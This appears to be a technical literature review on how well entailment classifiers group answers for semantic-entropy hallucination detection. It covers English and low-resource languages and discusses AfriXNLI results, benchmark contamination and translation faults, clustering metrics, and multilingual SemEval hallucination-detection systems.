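### Ready-made classifiers in 2026

People who compute semantic entropy are more likely to download a classifier than to fine-tune their own. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) tested three popular downloadable classifiers on AfriXNLI. All three had been trained on labelled pairs in several languages. Ogunade left out English, French and Swahili, for reasons explained below, and tested the other 15 languages.

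The smallest model, the six-layer MiniLM, averaged 41.0%. XLM-R-large averaged 52.3% and mDeBERTa 54.5%, a difference well within the margin of error, even though XLM-R-large has twice as many parameters. The gaps between these two were much larger in some individual languages. mDeBERTa was 22 points better in Igbo and 20 in Shona, while XLM-R-large was 15 points better in Amharic and 13 in Oromo. Ogunade did not find out which properties of a language make one model better than the other, so choosing a classifier by its size or average score could easily result in the worse one for a given language.

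These scores can be compared with those in the table by averaging over the same 15 languages. XLM-R-large trained with only English labels averages 47.9%, and the ready-made version trained with labels in several languages averages 52.3%. AfroXLMR-76L, also trained with only English labels, averages 65.2%. Pretraining on text in the tested languages therefore raised the average about four times as much as adding labelled pairs in other languages. This comparison is rough because it spans two studies with different training details.

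Ogunade also found that the classifiers were overconfident. A standard correction divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 means the original probabilities were too extreme. The best values for the African development pairs were 1.7 for mDeBERTa, 2.7 for XLM-R-large and 4.1 for MiniLM. If a classifier gives "entailment" a probability of 95% and splits the rest evenly between the other labels, the corrected probability is about 81% for mDeBERTa, 66% for XLM-R-large and 55% for MiniLM. With classifiers like these, a rule that links answers when the entailment probability is above 0.5 accepts more doubtful links than it seems to.

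#### Scores that are too good

Ogunade excluded English, French and Swahili because the classifiers had probably been trained on the answers. AfriXNLI took its pairs from XNLI, and 1,047 of its 1,050 English pairs match XNLI word for word. Developers often train classifiers on XNLI, so the test may include a classifier's own training examples. mDeBERTa, whose developers report training on XNLI's development pairs, scored 99.3% on the Swahili development pairs and 74.2% on the test pairs. XLM-R-large scored 97.8% on the Swahili test pairs and 100% on the English ones, but only 52.3% in the 15 other languages. These scores suggest that it was trained on the test pairs, though its documentation doesn't specify which parts of XNLI were used.

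Anyone who tests a downloaded classifier on XNLI could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy. Even the scores for the 15 remaining languages may be slightly too high, since the classifiers had seen many of the same pairs in other languages.

#### Scores that are too bad

A classifier can also score far too low if a program reads its output in the wrong order. MiniLM and mDeBERTa output their scores in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, while the XLM-R classifier uses the reverse order. Mixing up the two orders swaps entailment and contradiction, so even a perfect classifier would get only the neutral pairs right and score 33% on a balanced test. Ogunade warns that the mistake produces no error message.

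In semantic entropy, the same error would make the program group answers that contradict each other and separate those that agree, but the scores would still look like ordinary entropies.

### Do the errors lean towards "neutral" or "entailment"?

For semantic entropy, the direction of the errors matters more than their number, because missed entailments cause over-splitting and false ones cause over-merging. The scores above are overall accuracies, which don't show the direction. Recall for each label in each language (the share of pairs with that label that the classifier gets right) would show it, as would a confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier mistakes each label for each of the others. Such figures are hard to find for low-resource languages. Tiwari and colleagues recommend that researchers report results for each label alongside overall accuracy.

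On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the recalls for the three classes, so very different classifiers can have the same accuracy. The table shows three invented classifiers with 55% accuracy, about the level of mDeBERTa in Ogunade's test. As in the previous section, the link rate is the square of the entailment recall, assuming that errors in the two directions are independent. The false-link rate is for answers that are neutral in both directions. It assumes that every misread neutral pair is labeled "entailment", which is the worst case for the first two classifiers.

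| | Leans towards "neutral" | Leans towards "entailment" | Confuses only "neutral" and "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for entailment | 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Recall for neutral | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| Recall for contradiction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Link rate | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| False-link rate | up to 0.01 | up to 0.49 | 0 |

The first classifier would put almost every differently worded answer in its own group. The second would merge up to half of the unrelated pairs. The third would make no grouping errors, because two-way entailment depends only on whether the label is "entailment", so confusing the other two labels has no effect. Grouping at 55% accuracy could therefore be anywhere from perfect to nearly useless, although the third case is unlikely in practice.

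*IrokoBench* reports one extreme case. When Adelani and colleagues machine-translated the test into English, LLaMaX 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, scored exactly 33.3% for all 17 source languages, almost certainly because it gave every pair the same label. Using it for grouping would put all answers in one group or each in its own group, the two extremes in the previous section, and its accuracy would be 33.3% in both cases.

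Even recall for entailment on XNLI would not be enough to determine the link rate. XNLI's first sentences are about twice as long as its second ones, so in a typical entailment pair the longer sentence entails the shorter one but not the reverse. Semantic entropy needs entailment in both directions between answers, which can be any length but are often far shorter than XNLI's sentences.

### Faults in the tests

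XNLI's labels were assigned to the English sentence pairs, and translation can change the relation between two sentences. Conneau and colleagues found a Chinese example in which someone is standing in the English premise and upright in the hypothesis. The translator rendered "upright" as "sitting upright", which turned the entailment into a contradiction. Conneau and colleagues had trouble finding other examples and took this as a sign that such errors are rare.

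They also asked two bilingual annotators to label 100 pairs each in English and in French. The annotators agreed with the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This suggests that the labels are about as accurate in French as in English, but French is close to English and has many professional translators, so the result doesn't show whether the labels are accurate in the other languages. Researchers have since found translation errors in the Hindi and Urdu parts of XNLI, which may explain some of the classifiers' low scores in those languages.

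AfriXNLI has more room for such errors. The translators for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked mostly from the French version, so a pair could change meaning when it was translated into French or again when it was translated from French. Language coordinators reviewed the translations. Adelani and colleagues also ran an automatic quality check, but it relies on an encoder that was not pretrained on Lingala, Twi or Wolof, and they concluded that its low scores for those languages were unreliable. The test is therefore hardest to check in the languages where a classifier is most likely to fail.

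The low entailment scores in Lingala seem to come from a fault in the test. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025) lists Lingala as missing from XLM-R's pretraining text, which would explain a low score for XLM-R. But AfroXLMR-76L, which did cover Lingala, scored 33.3%, and GPT-4o scored 32.7%, both near chance. Translating the Lingala pairs into English didn't lift any model clearly above chance either. On the two other tests in *IrokoBench*, GPT-4o did about as well in Lingala as in the average African language, with 61% against 60% on knowledge questions and 51% against 53% on arithmetic problems. The simplest explanation is that the Lingala labels don't match their pairs, perhaps because someone shuffled the rows, though this is an inference from the scores.

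Models can also label some pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences. Crowd workers asked to write a contradicting sentence often just add a negation, and Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the top two cues for contradiction in every XNLI language. They cite a score of 53% for an English classifier that sees only one sentence of each pair. mDeBERTa's 54.5% in African languages is barely higher, so part of that score may come from such cues. Negation cues don't help a model tell apart answers such as "Paris" and "London", which contain no negation.

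### Pairs in two languages

A language model asked a question in Yoruba may answer partly in English. Adelani and colleagues attribute some of the poor results in *IrokoBench* to models' inability to respond in the user's language. If five sampled answers are in Yoruba and five are in English, an entailment model that can't compare across the two languages will split the sample in two, even when all the answers mean the same thing.

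XNLI can be used to test models on a premise in one language and a hypothesis in another, but Conneau and colleagues did not try this. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six small language models in *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2026). They generated pairs from logical templates built on words such as "all", "some" and "no", machine-translated them into Arabic, French, German, Hindi and Swahili, and tested 1,000 pairs for every combination of languages.

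Most of the models were near chance whether or not the languages matched. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored between 29% and 33% on every mixed combination. Only Fanar-9B, a model with a focus on Arabic, did clearly better. It scored 65% when both sentences were in English and averaged 51% over the 30 mixed combinations, ranging from 41% to 67%.

Fanar-9B's accuracy also depended on which sentence was in which language. It scored 61% with an Arabic premise and a German hypothesis, and 49% with the languages reversed. Two-way entailment runs the classifier in both directions, so a pair of answers in different languages always has to pass in the harder direction too.

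This test is narrow because it uses templates. A machine translator can easily change the scope of "all" or "no", and with it the correct label, and Abdaljalil and colleagues treat translation quality as a remaining limitation. The results also concern language models that answer a prompt, while semantic entropy usually groups answers with fine-tuned encoders. For those encoders, the nearest evidence is AfriXNLI, where accuracy depends mainly on whether the language was in the pretraining text. An encoder that can't interpret Ewe on its own is unlikely to match an Ewe answer with an English one.

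## What goes wrong when short factual answers are compared?

XNLI and the tests built on it measure how well a classifier judges whether one full sentence follows from another. When the classifier is used for semantic entropy, it more often has to judge whether short answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same. A classifier that does well on these tests can still do poorly at comparing short answers, in English as well as in Bengali.

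### How answers differ from benchmark sentences

A bare name entails nothing by itself, so the method puts the question in front of each answer. Few training pairs look like "What is the capital of France? Paris", and the shared question makes the two halves of the input nearly identical. If one half ends in "Paris" and the other in "London", six of the seven words match. A classifier that treats shared wording as a sign of entailment would put these two answers in the same cluster.

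Semantic entropy also needs a slightly different relation from entailment. Suppose a model answers "Paris" on one run and "Paris, the largest city in France" on the next. The longer answer entails the shorter one but not vice versa, so even a perfect entailment classifier would put them in separate groups under the strict two-way test, although both give the same reply to the question. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* calls the relation needed here factual equivalence, meaning that two answers to a question give the same fact.

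Answers that entail each other give the same fact, but the reverse isn't always true. So this mismatch can only cause over-splitting, and a more accurate entailment classifier wouldn't remove it. The looser test that Farquhar and colleagues used on biographies would keep the two Paris answers together, since one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

### How well grouping works in English

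Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, audited the groups made by DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge, a larger relative of the usual classifier. They drew 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and had Llama-3.1-8B answer each one ten times. Claude 4.5 then judged whether each group held only equivalent answers and whether different groups had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its judgments. They reported that the grouping was 94% accurate. Most errors were refusals wrongly placed in separate groups, where the model had said in different ways that it didn't know.

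This is encouraging, direct evidence about grouping. But if the 94% is a share of questions, the plausible range for a sample of 100 is about 88% to 97%. A reviewer who sees a finished grouping and a verdict on it is also more likely to approve it than one who sorts the answers from scratch. For this dataset, Lamb and colleagues put ten worked examples in the prompt, which probably keeps the answers short and similar in form, so the classifier has fewer chances to make mistakes.

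The split refusals may even have raised the AUROC. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and the AUROC rises when wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores. Splitting ten refusals into several groups gives the question a high uncertainty score, even though the grouping is wrong.

In another check, Lamb and colleagues marked Llama's TriviaQA answers as right or wrong both by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer and by two-way entailment with it. The two methods agreed on 91% of answers, but we can't tell from this figure which method was right on the other 9%.

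#### The POTATO comparison

McCabe and colleagues compared several methods of grouping answers with one annotator's groupings. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and kept 131 of them as a set called POTATO. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning. Three measures show how closely each method matched the annotator's groups.

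- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of all answer pairs on which the method and the person agree, whether they both put the pair together or both keep it apart.
- **The Fowlkes–Mallows index** looks only at pairs that someone put together. It is √(precision × recall). Recall is the share of the person's same-group pairs that the method also puts together, which is the link rate. Precision is the share of the method's same-group pairs that the person also puts together.
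- **Normalised mutual information** measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. A common version is 2·I / (H₁ + H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings and I is the amount by which knowing one grouping reduces the entropy of the other. It is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones.

An invented example shows how differently they can react. Ten answers have two real meanings, given seven and three times.

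| Method's groups | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Normalised mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 10 (all merged) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 3 (largest group split) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 1.09 |

The Fowlkes–Mallows index is about the same for the merged and the split groups, although merging gives an entropy of 0 and splitting gives an entropy well above the correct value. A method can therefore have a good index and still give misleading uncertainty scores.

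The next table shows the results for POTATO. The embedding methods group answers whose sentence embeddings are close together. The radius is the distance within which two answers count as neighbours, and HDBSCAN needs no fixed radius. Each cell gives pairwise agreement, the Fowlkes–Mallows index and normalised mutual information, in that order.

| Method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
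|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 / 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.71 |
| Two-way entailment, DeBERTa | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 0.61 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 / 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.86 / 0.65 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.79 / 0.85 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.88 / 0.51 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.79 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.25 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 / 0.68 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.70 / 0.41 |

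DeBERTa did about as well as GPT-4o-mini overall, and McCabe and colleagues chose it for their other experiments because it was cheaper. They gave it the answers without the question. On ambiguous questions, it disagreed with the annotator on 15% of answer pairs.

The scores for questions with one meaning call for some caution. On these questions no link can be false, so pairwise agreement equals the link rate and the Fowlkes–Mallows index equals its square root. If DeBERTa had a link rate of 0.89 on every such question, its index would be 0.94, but the index in the table is 0.89. An average index of 0.89 fits any average link rate between about 0.79 and 0.89, and a rate of 0.89 is possible only if the classifier linked nearly all pairs on some questions and nearly none on others. The embedding scores are also odd, because pairwise agreement on these questions falls between radii of 0.10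 and 0.15, although a larger radius should join more answers and so raise agreement. A link rate of 0.8 to 0.9 is therefore a safer estimate for DeBERTa in English than 0.89.

### What happens when the answers differ in form

The classifier does much worse when equivalent answers look different. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* compared correct answers from a language model, treating any two correct answers to the same question as equivalent. In 1,000 pairs, one answer was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. Entailment classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 means equivalent. Another 1,000 pairs matched a correct sentence from the model with the bare name in the dataset, such as "Paris", and averaged 0.27.

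The paper defines the entailment score in two ways, as a yes-or-no result of the two-way test and as a graded probability. If the averages come from the yes-or-no version, the link rates are 29% and 27%. If they come from the graded version, at most 58% and 54% of the pairs could have scored above 0.5, because larger shares would have raised the averages. Either way, the link rate is far below the English figures from POTATO. The results don't conflict, because the researchers chose these pairs for their differences in form, while the answers in an ordinary sample often look alike.

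The paper presents the 0.29 average as a sign that entailment is the wrong test, which is only partly convincing. Once the question is included, "It is Paris." and the full sentence do entail each other, so a low score on that pair is a classifier error that better training could fix. Pairs like "Paris" and "Paris, the largest city in France" would need a different test, but the average doesn't show how many of the 1,000 pairs were of this kind. Some correct answers may also differ in substance, for instance if one gives a year and the other a full date.

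General sentence encoders have the opposite problem, because they can score contradictory answers as similar. When the researchers changed only the key fact in correct answers, one encoder still gave the original and altered versions an average similarity of 0.91. The score reflected their shared topic but little of their disagreement.

The researchers then trained an encoder to recognise factual equivalence. It reads the question with one answer at a time. Each training example has two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question, and training pulls the embeddings of the correct answers together and pushes the incorrect one away. The training answers came from Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. The tests used other models and datasets, and half of the datasets had questions about images. Replacing only the entailment classifier with this encoder raised the average AUROC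 of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. Most of the text-only gain came from TriviaQA (0.577 to 0.840) and WebQuestions (0.488 to 0.719), while HotpotQA improved less (0.674 to 0.725).

This is the best evidence so far that the comparison step limits semantic entropy in English, but the size of the gain depends on the setup because the baseline was unusually weak. Lamb and colleagues got 0.755 on TriviaQA with entailment grouping, using one of the same models (Qwen2.5-7B) at the same temperature. However, they included example answers in the prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

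The trained encoder uses the question, but that accounts for only a small part of its advantage. When a version for a related uncertainty score was retrained without the question, its average AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.742, though it fell in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. The choice of incorrect answers mattered more. Training with answers to unrelated questions as the incorrect examples gave an AUROC of 0.705, because the encoder could then tell answers apart by topic alone.

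### What other languages add

If differences in form cause most of the errors in English, languages with more ways to write the same answer should have more errors. Examples of such variation are easy to find, but most of what follows about its effect on grouping is prediction. The classifier's general accuracy in the language also matters, and it is often low for languages missing from the pretraining text.

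#### Names with several spellings

A name from another language often has no single accepted spelling. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found this when translating English questions and answers about capitals, countries and official languages into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. For "Kingston Rd", one translation model spelled out the letters R and D in Hindi (किंग्स्टन आरडी), while another wrote the Hindi form of "road" (किंग्स्टन रोड). Some models translated the company name Future Shop as "shop of the future". These examples come from translation systems, but a language model that answers in Hindi has to make the same choices.

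Datta and colleagues checked 600 translated pairs by hand and found about 90% correct. Most of the errors were typos or variations in how a language writes a name. In a constructed example, their Hindi reference answer for Mertzon, a town in Texas, is मर्टजोन, but another writer might spell it मर्टज़ोन, with a dot under one letter to mark the "z" sound. Hindi writers often leave this dot out.

Variant spellings should cause over-splitting. The nearest measurement comes from Datta and colleagues, who counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string. A hand check of 750 answers found this rule right in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages. Spelling variation could explain some of that gap, but the check compared answers with references rather than with each other, and an entailment model can tolerate differences that a string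 match can't.

Spelling can also distort the evaluation. If a model gives the right name in several spellings and the classifier treats them as different answers, the uncertainty score rises. The string match may also mark the answer wrong because its spelling differs from the reference. The high score then appears to have detected a mistake, so these two errors, both caused by spelling, improve the AUROC.

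Different names can also be merged. In Hindi, Llama-70B wrongly answered "Albemarle" (अल्बेमार्ल) to the question about Mertzon. If a classifier's vocabulary lacks the script and its tokenizer replaces every unknown piece with the same placeholder, two different names can become identical inputs, and training on English pairs would not help the classifier tell them apart. Other tokenizers break unknown text into bytes, which keeps the names distinct but gives the classifier fragments that were rare in its training data. Running a classifier's tokenizer on two names is an easy way to check whether they become identical.

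#### Names that change their endings or beginnings

Many languages change a name according to its role in the sentence. In Zulu, Durban is "iTheku", but "in Durban" is "eThekwini". A model asked where an event took place could correctly answer with either form. Finnish also changes the name: "Pariisiin" means "to Paris" and "Pariisista" means "from Paris". Both examples are constructed.

The Zulu forms should cause over-splitting, especially if the classifier has seen little Zulu or related text. The Finnish forms could cause over-merging if a question asks which way a train was travelling and the classifier recognises the name but ignores the ending. Both are predictions, and overall accuracy on XNLI-style tests can't confirm or refute them because those tests don't separate errors caused by inflection from other errors.

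#### Numbers and dates

A Bengali answer can give a year as "1971" or in Bengali digits as "১৯৭১". An Indian source may write "1 crore" where another writes "10 million". These constructed examples should cause over-splitting in a classifier that has rarely seen the local form. A classifier that can't read Bengali digits may also make the reverse error, treating "১৯৭১" and "১৯৭২" (1972) as equivalent because the rest of the input matches.

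Calendars are harder still. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Gregorian one, so the Battle of Adwa took place in 1896 in the Gregorian calendar and 1888 in the Ethiopian. A model answering in Amharic might give either year. A classifier would reasonably label the two answers contradictory, as would a human reader who didn't know which calendar each used. Two answers of "1888" that use different calendars are identical strings, so every classifier should merge them. Better entailment accuracy wouldn't fix this, though a prompt that specifies the calendar might. These effects on grouping are also predictions.

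#### Answers in English or a related language

Datta and colleagues observed that language models often answered in English when the question was in another language, so they wrote prompts in each language to prevent it. Without such prompts, sampled answers may be in a mixture of languages. Answers can also mix related languages that use different scripts. For example, a model asked in Urdu for the capital of France might write "پیرس" on one run and the Hindi form "पेरिस" on another.

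A mixture of languages among the answers should cause over-splitting. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the near-chance scores of most small language models on mixed-language sentence pairs. Names may be easier to match than sentences when both languages use the same script, because they can be spelled the same way, as "Paris" is in English and German.

Datta and colleagues grouped answers with LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder, so their results on detecting false answers don't test an entailment model. They treated answers as equivalent if the similarity between them exceeded 0.75, a threshold that native speakers helped choose. Such an encoder should handle translations better, but it may group together answers that differ only in the key fact. The English encoder that gave such pairs an average similarity of 0.91 would merge most of them at that threshold, although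 scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable.

Several kinds of variation can occur in one sample, which multiplies the number of written forms. For example, a name with two spellings and two grammatical forms can be written four ways. If ten answers use these forms three, three, two and two times, and the classifier matches only identical strings, the uncertainty score is 1.37 even though the model gave the same answer every time. A real disagreement, with the ten answers split seven to three between two different answers, scores 0.61.

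## Do entailment-based consistency checks fail in low-resource languages?

A consistency check samples several answers from a language model and scores how well they agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping the answers with an entailment model, and other checks use an entailment model without grouping. If entailment models misjudge unfamiliar languages, all of these checks should perform worse in those languages. The closest early test found that one check did perform worse. However, the language model in that test wrote almost nothing usable in most of the languages with the worst results, so the entailment model may not be the cause.

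### Biographies in 19 languages

In *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024) asked BLOOMZ-mt, then the largest openly available multilingual model, for biographies of 500 people. All 500 had Wikipedia articles in each of the study's 19 languages. The researchers sampled five texts per person and language, using a machine-translated version of the prompt "Tell me a biography of" followed by the name.

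Kang and colleagues used XLM-R-large as their entailment model, fine-tuned on XNLI pairs in the nine study languages that XNLI covers, where its accuracy averaged 85.4%. For each sentence of a biography, the classifier estimates the probability that each sentence of a comparison text entails it, and the highest of these probabilities is the sentence's score. They compared the biography with the person's Wikipedia article to get the reference score. For the consistency score, they compared it with the language model's other samples about the same person and averaged the results.

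The consistency score is attractive for low-resource languages because it needs no reference text. Kang and colleagues calculated its correlation with the reference score in each language to see whether it could replace that score.

| Language | Correlation | XNLI pairs in training | Usable share of texts | Usable texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.56 | yes | 92% | 2,300 |
| English | 0.55 | yes | 96% | 2,400 |
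| French | 0.52 | yes | 93% | 2,300 |
| German | 0.50 | yes | 3% | 70 |
| Spanish | 0.46 | yes | 92% | 2,300 |
| Bulgarian | 0.42 | yes | 12% | 300 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | no | 20% | 500 |
| Thai | 0.36 | yes | 73% | 1,800 |
| Vietnamese | 0.35 | yes | 71% | 1,800 |
| Swedish | 0.30 | no | 0.7% | 20 |
| Indonesian | 0.28 | no | 36% | 900 |
| Hungarian | 0.24 | no | 0.9% | 20 |
| Ukrainian | 0.23 | no | 15% | 400 |
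| Russian | 0.16 | yes | 28% | 700 |
| Persian | 0.13 | no | 3% | 80 |
| Italian | 0.12 | no | 3% | 80 |
| Finnish | 0.09 | no | 3% | 80 |
| Korean | 0.05 | no | 4% | 100 |
| Romanian | 0.00 | no | 2% | 50 |

The last two columns are calculated. A text counts as usable if an automatic detector could identify its language and that language matched the prompt. The counts are rough and assume 2,500 texts per language. For example, the count for Indonesian is 900, while Kang and colleagues report more than 1,000.

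They single out Finnish, Italian and Persian as languages where the correlation is often not statistically significant. Korean belongs in this group too, because a correlation of 0.05 needs more than 1,500 texts to be statistically significant and Korean had fewer than 1,000. Based on the estimated counts, so do Romanian, Hungarian and Swedish.

The consistency score agreed less with the reference score in Finnish than in English, and noise does not explain the difference. With about 80 texts, the 95% range for the Finnish correlation is −0.13 to 0.30, well below the English range of 0.52 to 0.58. Agreement was also lower in Korean and Persian than in English. Kang and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful only in higher-resource languages.

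### Why the correlations fell

BLOOMZ-mt often failed to write in the language of the prompt. Its German outputs were mostly in English. For Korean, Finnish and Persian, the language detector could not identify any language in about nine in ten outputs, and the average output was two or three tokens long. Kang and colleagues removed texts in the wrong language before scoring, which left very few to score.

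This causes a problem beyond small samples, because a consistency score needs at least two texts about the same person. If the usable Finnish texts were spread randomly over the 500 people, only about 13% of those texts, or 11, would have another usable text about the same person. The counts for Persian and Korean would be about 10 and 15. Usable texts probably cluster around certain names, which would raise these numbers. If the comparisons also included the unusable samples, many of the Finnish scores would measure how well a Finnish sentence matched an empty or foreign-language text.

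Some of the averages that Kang and colleagues report for these languages are also inconsistent. They define the "unverifiable" score as one minus the larger of the entailment and contradiction scores, so the average unverifiable and entailment scores can't add up to more than 1. But they add up to 1.48 in Hungarian (0.97 and 0.51) and 1.19 in Korean. The two averages must cover different sets of texts, perhaps because empty outputs count in only one of them.

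The classifier could probably handle these languages. XLM-R's pretraining text includes all 19, and in the AfriXNLI results, coverage in pretraining mattered most for accuracy. The six languages that Kang and colleagues call high-resource are the ones in BLOOM's pretraining text, which is why Vietnamese and Indonesian rank above German and Russian. "Low-resource" in this study therefore reflects the pretraining of the model that wrote the biographies, not that of the classifier. None of the 19 languages is like Yoruba or Igbo, on which XLM-R scored near chance.

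Labelled training pairs may explain part of the pattern. The correlation averages 0.43 over the nine languages with XNLI pairs in the training data and 0.18 over the other ten. German fits this explanation, as it had XNLI pairs and reached 0.50 with about 70 usable texts, while Italian had none and reached 0.12 with about 80. A small sample therefore does not by itself produce a low correlation, though the German figure is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.30 to 0.66. Russian and Japanese are exceptions, since Russian had XNLI pairs but reached only 0.16, and Japanese had none but reached 0.37. Kang and colleagues leave Russian out when they list the XNLI languages with high correlations.

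#### One classifier produced both scores

The same classifier produced both scores, so a high correlation does not prove that either is right. Suppose a classifier ignored the comparison text and scored each sentence only on its wording, with high scores for vague sentences and low scores for specific ones. Its reference and consistency scores would be identical, giving a correlation of 1, but neither would measure anything useful.

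A low correlation is just as ambiguous. If the language model repeats the same false birthplace in all five samples, even a perfect classifier will give that sentence a high consistency score and a low reference score. Models probably repeat mistakes more in some languages than in others. Reference scores also depend on the length of the Wikipedia article, because a short article supports fewer true statements than a long one.

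Human judgements could separate these explanations, but the study has them only for English and Chinese, where one author per language checked the texts against Wikipedia. Across the two languages, the share of facts that the annotators found supported had a correlation of 0.31 with the consistency score and 0.49 with the reference score. In English alone, the correlation with the reference score was only 0.31, so entailment scoring probably worked at least as well in Chinese. This is direct evidence that an entailment model can judge factual support in Chinese, which has plenty of training data.

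The consistency score did worse on sentences with a single fact, which are closer in length to the answers that semantic entropy usually compares. Single-fact sentences averaged 10 words, compared with 46 for ordinary examples, and the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.23. Kang and colleagues also used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores pick out fully supported sentences. The consistency score got 40 on ordinary examples, where random guessing got 11, and 61 on single facts, where random guessing got 52. Most of its advantage over guessing disappeared on single facts, even though both languages are high-resource.

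### What this implies for semantic entropy

The study did not compute semantic entropy, so its evidence is indirect. Its consistency score does not group answers, and each comparison checks entailment in only one direction, which is more lenient than requiring it in both.

The score is also less sensitive to classifier errors because it averages over samples. If a classifier misses a quarter of the true entailments, the average drops by roughly a quarter, and the texts may still rank in the same order. By the arithmetic given earlier, the same miss rate in each direction would almost always split a group of ten equivalent but differently worded answers, so a weak classifier would probably harm semantic entropy more than it harms the average. The difference is smaller when answers repeat the same wording, which short answers do far more often than biographies.

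The results also depend heavily on BLOOMZ-mt. Current models write fluent Korean, Italian and German, so repeating the experiment with a newer model would remove most of the unusable text in those languages. A low correlation would then be better evidence about the classifier's performance.

### The Mu-SHROOM shared task

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a shared task in 14 languages where 43 teams ran their systems on the same data. The organisers wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, generated answers with 38 openly available language models, and picked one answer per question that was fluent, in the right language and apparently wrong somewhere. Annotators highlighted the parts of each chosen answer that Wikipedia did not support, and the systems had to find those parts.

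Choosing fluent answers by hand avoids the main weakness of the biography study. This matters most in Basque, where Vázquez and colleagues found 68 fluency errors in a random sample of 100 model outputs, compared with one each in Spanish and French.

Systems are scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. These scores are hard to compare across languages. Annotators agreed least in English (0.49 on a similar measure) and most in Italian (0.87). The share of unsupported text also differs, so marking every character scores 0.54 in Swedish and 0.19 in Spanish.

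#### An entailment system in English and Arabic

Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used a DeBERTa entailment model in English and Arabic. Their system splits an answer into small units, such as the verb and the time phrase, and uses the entailment model to check each unit against background text from GPT-4. It combines the result with the answering model's token probabilities and marks units with a low combined score.

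Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir's system reached an IoU of 0.358 in English and 0.205 in Arabic. When they replaced only the tool that splits up Arabic sentences, the Arabic score rose to 0.28. This closed about half the gap, so at least that half was not due to the entailment model. They identify the classifier only as "DeBERTa", so it may have been an English-only model applied to Arabic, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

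*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that marking every character as hallucinated scores 0.349 in English and 0.361 in Arabic. The entailment system barely beat this baseline in English and scored below it in Arabic with either tool. The system compares answers with background text, so its scores don't measure whether the classifier can match two sampled answers.

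#### Consistency systems without an entailment model

Vemula and Krishnamurthy report a "semantic entropy" for all 14 languages, but they calculate it from sentence embeddings without grouping the answers. They find phrases in 20 resampled answers that resemble a phrase in the original answer, turn the similarities into probabilities and take the entropy. As printed, the formula gives its maximum value, log 20 or 3.0, when all 20 matches are identical, whereas ordinary semantic entropy would be 0. They also drew the samples from Llama-3.2-3B, which may not have written the original answer. Their results therefore don't show how well semantic entropy works with an entailment model.

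Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, sampled new answers from the model that wrote the original answer and used XLM-R to align each word of the original with its closest match in every new answer. The system marks a word if its typical similarity to these matches falls below a threshold. The researchers set a separate threshold for each answering model, using labelled examples in ten languages.

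In those ten languages, the system's average IoU was 40.9%, against 37.5% for marking everything. Catalan, Czech, Basque and Persian had no labelled examples, so Wastl and colleagues borrowed thresholds from other languages. The average there fell to 28.1%, against 26.9% for marking everything, and in Basque the system did worse than that baseline. Most of the 13-point fall reflects differences between the test sets, since the baseline fell by 11 points too. The system's advantage over the baseline shrank from 3.4 points to 1.2.

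Wastl and colleagues blame the borrowed thresholds. This is plausible because XLM-R's pretraining text includes all four languages and, as the earlier arithmetic showed, a threshold from one language can fail in another. A consistency check can therefore do badly in a new language even when its encoder was trained on that language. When the answering model had more than eight billion parameters, self-consistency nearly always beat asking GPT-4o-mini to find the errors, but GPT-4o-mini generally did better for smaller models.

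Another entry, *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), adapts SelfCheckGPT, a consistency check designed for English, but its best version has GPT-4o judge answers using web search results.

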